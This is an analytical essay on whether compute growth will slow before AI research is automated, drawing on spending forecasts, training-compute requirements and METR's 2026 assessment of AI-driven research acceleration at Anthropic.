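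Genewein and colleagues counter that automation can supply additional researchers faster than the work gets harder. They cite an estimate that sustaining the historical improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. But that growth includes better chips and rising investment. If only algorithms improved, at the threefold yearly rate the paper gives, the same increase would take about 2.6 years. They also limit the argument to the thinking that research requires, because additional researchers still need to run experiments.

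In a follow-up essay, Naam also questions how much the additional thinking would help. In the tests he reviews, running many agents in parallel solved problems faster but did much less to solve harder ones, and adding more agents sometimes stopped bringing any further benefit. If AI research works the same way, a company would need better AI researchers more than additional copies of the ones it had.

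Naam calls his estimate of the loop's strength tentative and asks for better data. If it is about right, automation would do little to replace hardware. In the simplest growth models, a loop with a fraction *s* of the strength needed to sustain itself multiplies the long-run growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − *s*). Naam's range for *s* is 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop would add about 11% to 25% to that growth. If those inputs grew half as fast, the loop would recover at most a quarter of the lost growth.

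## The case that compute growth slows first

Compute growth could slow before AI research is automated, and the slowdown could delay automation further. People who hold this view expect money, chips or electricity to run short around 2028 to 2030, and full automation to take until the 2030s or longer. Others often expect automated researchers to arrive soon, even when they disagree about what those researchers could achieve.

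### Money

Compute grows mainly because spending on it grows, and that spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. JPMorgan expects AI-related capital spending to nearly double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, according to the Chinese journalist 文 (2026) in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. If spending then doubled every year, it would reach about $11 trillion in 2030, close to a tenth of the world's current output. JPMorgan instead expects growth to almost stop by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow 12% that year, and the research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall about 10%. UBS forecast growth of 6%, according to Read in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

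Compute growth would slow sharply even if nobody cut spending. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* puts the consensus forecast for capital spending by the largest cloud companies at about $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030, or 19% growth a year. AI chips' performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If chips keep their share of the spending, the computing capacity these companies add annually would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

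In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that investors might hold back because nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, and overbuilding on that scale could waste hundreds of billions of dollars. They therefore expect investors to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and to see what each step earns before paying for the next.

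Larger increases in compute also take longer. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of waiting. They also estimate that OpenAI's compute, worth more than $15 billion in 2025, is growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

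OpenAI has so far grown faster than that. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company's forecast of its data centre capacity implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027, down from 3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Companies can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

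*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

### Chips, electricity and local opposition

Physical limits have slowed construction less than forecasts of a slowdown might suggest. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that chip production would allow a training run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. Within that fiftyfold range, growth could continue on trend or slow markedly.

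The largest training runs may need about 10 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, which only the largest power plants can generate. Developers can spread a run over several data centres. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, slightly faster than the 2.1-fold growth in the power used for frontier training.

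Local opposition to data centres grew suddenly in 2026. American communities passed 173 moratoriums on them in June, compared with 8 a year earlier (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called public opposition the most immediate danger to the AI boom. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

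However, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the moratoriums project by project and found that most don't affect the planned projects because of the sites they cover, the permits they restrict or their timing. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, it expects delays to only 2.3, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts it expects to come online in 2027. State governments could cause more delay. In Texas, an audit ordered by the governor is adding months to projects that need a grid connection, and SemiAnalysis did not count a separate pause in the state.

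Growth in training compute can also slow, regardless of supply, when developers stop lengthening their training runs. Since 2020, they have lengthened their largest runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers would reach this limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. In a 2025 podcast, Edelman of Epoch AI expected training compute to grow 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, instead of 5-fold, once runs stopped getting longer. If it grew 2.75-fold a year from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it would still reach about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030.

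### Epoch AI's case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examined whether investment, data, chips or power would prevent training compute from growing 4-fold to 5-fold a year until 2030, and found that none clearly would. Spending plans in 2025 already supported the trend until 2028. If developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would justify the hundreds of billions of dollars needed by 2030. Epoch AI considered a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

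The study's projection is harder to reconcile with its own forecast for chips, which projected that the world's installed capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew 4-fold a year for five years and runs did not get longer, the largest run's share of that capacity would rise from 2.5% to about 40%. If capacity instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as it did on average from 2022, the share would stay below 7%. Training compute growth of 4-fold a year until 2030 is therefore plausible if chip production keeps its recent pace, but not if it slows as the spending forecasts imply.

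Past predictions of a slowdown are a reason for caution about this case. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that progress would require a partial turn away from using ever more compute, but training compute kept growing rapidly. The financial argument is stronger now because spending is a much larger part of the economy than it was then.

### How long a slowdown would delay AI

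Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay from a model with two equations:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

METR's time horizon, Y, is the length of software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. It depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C. Algorithmic efficiency improves with experiment compute E. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

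The second equation has no term for researchers, so AI labour cannot speed up algorithmic progress in this model. In the long run, the exponential growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times that of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, a slowdown in compute growth therefore slows the growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency in the same proportion. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

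They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it isn't evidence for the assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on experiments.

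One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which the company's compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the current trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are also diminishing, the delay in reaching even a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

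An appendix also accounts for human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. This hardly changes the result, as halving compute growth still reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45%. With the appendix's values, however, a fall in compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold a year would cause no delay if AI raised growth in effective research labour from 1.6-fold to about 6.7-fold a year. The forecast of a seven-year delay therefore assumes either that AI does not multiply research labour or that additional labour is useless without more experiments.

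Progress since the paper appeared also makes its delays look too long for nearer milestones. At the paper's historical rate of one doubling every seven months, METR's early 2026 estimate of 12 hours would grow to one month, or about 167 working hours, by mid-2028. Most of that progress would come before OpenAI's projected slowdown had much effect.

### Automation despite a slowdown

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), includes both a slowdown and growing AI labour. He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which yearly growth falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Algorithmic efficiency S improves at the rate

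$$\dot S=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},$$

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when f reaches 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human attention.

The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 f is 25% to 50% and efficiency is growing 5-fold a year. In the middle of his range for the speed of automation, raising f from 50% to 99% requires about 500,000 times more effective compute. At his initial growth rates, effective compute rises 13-fold a year, so this would take about five years. His median date for 99% automation is 2032.

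Compute growth slows first in Kwa's model, but automation follows only a few years later. If efficiency kept growing 5-fold a year, slowing compute growth from 2.6-fold to 2-fold a year would reduce effective compute growth only from 13-fold to 10-fold. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency growth would slow too. Kwa's more hopeful result depends on AI labour making up for some of the experiments lost to slower compute growth.

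Kwa describes his parameters as educated guesses, and he tests only one path for compute. Still, he found that automation would come after 2036 only if progress hit a wall, if people deliberately slowed it, or if automation advanced slowly and discoveries also became much harder to find. The wall he describes includes both slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 and a failure to find new ways of spending resources to improve AI.

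### Slower forecasts

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in April and May. The panel forecast when an AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

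AI research is one occupation among hundreds, so AI could automate it long before the panel's milestone. The panel also underestimated progress in the short term. The median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

In an earlier pilot survey by METR (2025) and the same institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, so most of the increase would have to come from better methods.

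The question is still open, but a two-year period has to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year makes the 20% figure look low. If the earlier pace was close to the 2018 to 2024 average, Anthropic would need to increase its current pace by 50% and average that faster pace over 2027 and 2028.

Most estimated dates for the slowdown in compute growth fall between 2028 and 2030, while those for the automation of AI research range from 2027 to 2050. Which comes first depends much more on when automation arrives than on when compute growth slows.

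| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI spending almost stops growing | Early 2028 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, from OpenAI's projections | OpenAI's compute growth slows | About 2028 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Funding can no longer sustain the pace | About 2029, without a commercial breakthrough |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Growth in training compute can continue | Until 2030 |
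| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| METR | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |

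## How much training compute automated research needs

AI research will be automated before the slowdown only if developers can train a model capable of doing it by then. Nobody knows how much training compute that takes. Forecasters have based estimates on comparisons with the human brain, the gap between AI's first useful research work and full automation, and trends in what models can do.

Any estimate of the training compute needed should state which year's algorithms it assumes, because better algorithms keep lowering the figure. Suppose a capability takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. With 2026 algorithms, it would take about 10²⁷ FLOP if efficiency triples every year, or 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency grows tenfold every year.

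### Anchors from the human brain

In 2020, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Her lowest estimate, or "anchor", was the computation a brain does while a person grows up and gets an education. A brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so this comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was the total computation in animals' nervous systems over all of evolution. She gave most weight to figures in between, for training a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain.

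All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra then estimated how quickly algorithms would improve, and her median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050.

The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, and later models have narrowed that range only a little. Grok 4 took about 500 times the compute of the lowest anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP, and could not replace a human researcher, so that anchor was too low even with the algorithms of 2025. The upper end is harder to test because past algorithmic progress is uncertain. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one trained in 2020 with 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP if algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, or with 10³² FLOP if it has grown tenfold every year. AI's current position on Cotra's scale is therefore uncertain by a factor of more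 than 1,000.

### From first usefulness to full automation

In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson used the brain-based method but also described the period before full automation. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. His best guesses were that full automation would require about 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s, and that automating 20% of the tasks would require 10,000 times less, or about 10³² FLOP.

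If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2022, the full requirement falls to about 1.5 × 10³² FLOP by 2030, far more than developers could use in a training run by then. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, the requirement falls to 10²⁸ FLOP, which they could probably manage. With the same estimate of the requirement, the rate of algorithmic progress can therefore determine whether AI research is automated before growth in computing power slows.

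But this requirement now looks too high. Kwa's model assumes that AI could already do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. Training a frontier model of that time took perhaps 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to between 8 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If Kwa's assumption is about right, AI became able to do 20% of the tasks with at most a twentieth of the effective compute Davidson expected.

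His gap may have proved more accurate than his requirement. If it is measured from the first models that did a fifth of the work, fewer than four factors of ten in training compute remained at the start of 2026. Kwa's curve is much less steep. In the middle of his range, going from 50% to 99% takes 5.7 factors of ten, and going from 25% to 99% takes 7.1. These estimates rest on little data, because nobody has observed the upper part of the curve. The last few tasks could be unusually hard, or a model that can do most of the research may need little more compute to do the rest.

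### Extrapolating from task length and test scores

METR's time horizon gives a more direct estimate because it measures work. Whitfill and colleagues related its growth to growth in training compute, and the same method works with effective compute.

On METR's older trend, time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or roughly 10-fold growth a year. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year during the older trend, each tenfold increase in effective compute made time horizons about 2.9 times as long. If it grew 45-fold a year during the newer trend, each tenfold increase made them about 4 times as long.

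In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long. At these rates, reaching a one-year horizon would take another 3.7 to 4.8 factors of ten in training compute. But a one-year horizon at 50% reliability may not be enough to automate research. If the right target is a ten-year project, the range becomes 5.3 to 7.0 factors of ten.

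The trend may also accelerate, because each doubling could be easier than the last. Someone who can plan a year's work may need few new skills to plan two. METR points out that changing only the parameter for this effect in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. *Over eight months of progress in two* instead set that model's doubling time to a hypothetical one month and got full automation in January 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the skills involved in AI research are getting harder to measure.

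Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be extrapolated in the same way, but no score marks the point at which a model becomes an AI researcher. Scores rose by 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 10 to 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the AECI, the company's own version of the index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The difference corresponds to roughly half an order of magnitude of effective compute, or slightly more, so estimates that start from released models are slightly out of date.

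Researchers can predict pretraining loss from training compute, but it is a flawed measure of capability because, as Kaplan notes, it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 on the AECI against o3's 149. The relation between loss and capability has also changed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The rise in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

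| Method | What counts as enough | Factors of ten above the frontier of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's gap | All research tasks | Fewer than 4 |
| Time horizon | One-year tasks, half the time | 3.7 to 4.8 |
| Time horizon | Ten-year tasks, half the time | 5.3 to 7.0 |
| Kwa's curve | 99% of research tasks | 5.7 to 7.1 |

### The largest training run feasible in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The increase in compute from GPT-4 to such a run would be about as large as the increase from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page, to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected electricity to limit training runs first, followed by chip production.

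Training compute would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year to go from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, almost exactly that rate. But the total computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew no faster, the largest in 2030 would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

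In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, projects the compute of the largest pretraining run from the power that companies are likely to have. It grows from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, 10²⁹ in 2030 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. He assumes three months of pretraining, with the chips achieving 40% of their maximum speed.

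Nesov's figures also assume that chips calculate with numbers stored in 8 bits, which is faster than using more precise 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster with 8 bits, so the same hardware would perform only about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2030 if the developer used 16 bits. The model would not necessarily be worse by the same factor, because each operation would be more precise.

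Epoch AI's projection is therefore still usable as an upper limit, though a run of that size may come a year late. If the largest run were only a quarter of the projected size, the shortfall would be 0.6 orders of magnitude, much less than the uncertainty about algorithms over the same years.

### Counting the factors of ten before a slowdown

Suppose a frontier training run at the start of 2026 used 10²⁶ FLOP, and compute growth slows at the start of 2030. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year until then, the last run before the slowdown will use about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, an increase of 2.1 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency grows 5-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumed for early 2026, it will rise 625-fold, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. The combined gain is 4.9 orders of magnitude, so training a model as capable as the one from that last run would take about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the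 algorithms of early 2026.

The table repeats the calculation for other dates and growth rates. Each cell gives the gain from hardware, the gain from algorithms and their total, all in factors of ten.

| Yearly growth of training compute and efficiency | Slowdown at the start of 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold and 3-fold | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 1.6 + 1.9 = 3.5 | 2.4 + 2.9 = 5.3 |
| 3.3-fold and 5-fold | 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4 | 2.1 + 2.8 = 4.9 | 3.1 + 4.2 = 7.3 |
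| 4.5-fold and 10-fold | 1.3 + 2.0 = 3.3 | 2.6 + 4.0 = 6.6 | 3.9 + 6.0 = 9.9 |

All the runs before 2030 stay below Epoch AI's ceiling for 2030. In the fastest case, the run at the start of 2032 would take 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, four times that ceiling, so it is doubtful that all of that compute would be available.

A slowdown in 2028 would probably come before AI research is automated. Even in the fastest case, training compute grows by only 3.3 factors of ten by then, which might close the rest of Davidson's gap but would not meet the other requirements. In the middle case, it grows enough by 2030 to close Davidson's gap and meet the requirement for one-year tasks, and enough by 2032 to meet every requirement in the earlier table. The answer in the middle case can therefore depend on whether the slowdown comes in 2030 or 2032, and on whether automation requires a one-year or a ten-year horizon.

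The count makes two simplifying assumptions that bias it in opposite directions. It holds the pace of algorithmic progress constant, although METR found that development at Anthropic had already sped up. It also treats progress in hardware and algorithms as independent, although experiments use the same chips as training.

That second omission makes a large difference once growth in computing power slows. Suppose the middle case has reached 4.9 factors of ten in 2030 and full automation requires 7.1. Without a slowdown, the remaining 2.2 would take 1.8 years. If hardware growth falls to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, they would take 2.5 years. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as hardware growth, as it does in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, they would take more than five years.

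### Training runs smaller than outsiders assumed

In December 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken much less. Before then, the starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP would have looked low. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capability, according to 机器之心. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research.

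According to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the omission of later training stages does not explain why it is low. Anthropic had also expected larger runs. In a note published on Willison's blog in March 2025 (Willison, 2025), a writer reports hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger.

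Nesov lowered his estimates in response. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the first pretraining run of a 2027 frontier model, he now expects 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁷. Part of the change is only in units, because he now thinks Anthropic trains with 16-bit numbers. He also points out that "most" models need not include the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, and he uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as an example for Fable 5. Starting from that figure, training compute could grow by 2.8 orders of magnitude before reaching Epoch AI's ceiling, instead of 3.3.

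The disclosure mostly supports forecasts of early automation. Forethought assumed a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP, which was 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. If an automated researcher instead needs 20 times the compute of a typical frontier Claude model, the requirement is below 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only slightly more than Nesov now expects a single run to use in 2027. The disclosure also implies more room for growth, because Epoch AI's ceiling is 2,000 times a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only about 150 times the run that Nesov had assumed for 2026.

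That room is available even without new chips. At 16-bit precision and Nesov's other assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months and draws roughly 50 megawatts. Nesov estimates that Anthropic had more than a gigawatt of computing power at the end of 2025. It could therefore have trained a model with ten times that compute by diverting chips from its customers and experiments. It could still do so after its chip purchases slowed.

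But the disclosure doesn't make today's models more capable or bring them closer to automating research. If they took less training compute than outsiders believed, their algorithms must be better than believed by the same factor, and their effective compute is unchanged. Algorithms then account for more of their capability, relative to hardware, than outsiders thought. In forecasts where much of the remaining progress comes from larger training runs, that progress has to come from something else if developers don't enlarge them.

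Anthropic's decision not to use more of its chips for training suggests that the chips were more valuable for other uses. One reason to keep models small is that larger ones cost more to run, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments and the production of training data need so much of it. If progress depends on that compute, slower growth in computing power would hurt even a company whose training runs are far smaller than the largest possible.

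IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If runs did not grow at all and algorithmic efficiency kept growing 5-fold a year, the middle case would gain only 1.4 factors of ten by 2028, 2.8 by 2030 and 4.2 by 2032, which is too slow for most of the requirements. Efficiency would have to grow about 16-fold a year to match the original middle case.

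## How far AI had sped up AI research by late 2026

Efficiency can grow that much faster only if AI greatly increases what researchers get done. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Other measurements are narrower, such as how much code people write or how productive they feel, and their results range from 1.4-fold to 12-fold. These results conflict less than they seem to, because writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, and doubling what researchers get done does not make models improve twice as fast. Research and model improvement also depend on things that AI has not multiplied.

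### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from mid-August to the end of October 2026 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic for its data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

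*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that someone can state clearly and grade.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices in the analysis such as how to assume the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The choice among them matters more as models approach full marks on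 Anthropic's benchmarks, because their scores then depend on a few hard tasks.

Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that the trend no longer fits a single jump in capability, with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and otherwise growth at the old pace. The released models alone could still be read that way.

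The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4 estimate less reliable. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

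METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on AI's share. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The speedup therefore came almost entirely from partial automation.

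Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence of what AI had added to research. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

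Anthropic's estimates of the speedup had been approaching a factor of 2 for months. In April it said AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. Its public risk report in August still put the speedup below 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

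METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, meeting this threshold requires progress at twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. She thinks the company has already crossed it.

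### From faster progress to faster researchers

From this doubling, Cotra inferred perhaps a tenfold labour uplift. With training compute growing no faster than before, algorithmic gains have to be 2 to 3 times as fast to explain it, which takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She raised the figure to about 10 because discoveries get harder to find.

AI has to keep getting better at research just to hold progress at twice its old rate, because each gain in efficiency makes the next harder to find. Suppose efficiency used to grow tenfold a year, or by one factor of ten, and now grows by 2.65 factors of ten. At first, this takes 2.65², or about 7, times as much labour. After half a year, efficiency is 6.7 times as high as the old pace would have made it. If each tenfold gain makes further gains 25% harder to find, keeping up the new pace then takes about 10 times as much labour as the old trend would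 supply, and about 15 times after a full year. If the uplift stayed at 7, progress would gradually slow.

The estimate is most sensitive to how much labour matters relative to experiments, which Cotra weights equally. Ryan Greenblatt, whose essay Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* appeared in April 2026, proposes a similar formula:

$$\text{algorithmic progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

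where L is how fast researchers work and C is experiment compute. He attributes two-thirds of overall progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. Doubling overall progress then requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of about 5.3. But he also considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7 the required uplift is 3.7, and with 0.3 it is 21. According to Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8.

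The required uplift also depends heavily on which of METR's figures is right. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to four of them, assuming that AI caused 80% of the increase and that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. It doesn't account for discoveries getting harder to find.

| Overall speedup | Part due to AI | Speedup of algorithmic gains | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
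| 1.3× | 1.24× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 1.4× | 1.32× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| 1.9× | 1.72× | 2.1× | 3.8× |
| 3× | 2.6× | 3.4× | 9.3× |

The benchmark scores are compatible with an uplift of 2, which would mean that AI was a very good assistant, and with an uplift of 9, which would mean that people had become a small part of the research process. Independent evidence about how much researchers get done is therefore especially valuable.

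Cotra also treats growth in the AECI as growth in effective compute. If the relation between the two changed in 2026, perhaps because reinforcement learning improves benchmark scores more than other abilities, algorithmic progress may have sped up by less than she infers.

### Code and completed tasks

Companies can measure how much code they produce more easily than how much research progress they make. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

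Kwa (2026) worked out what eight times the code would mean for research. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI does not help with the rest of their work. In the simplest model, their total output rises by

$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx 2.8,$$

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding.

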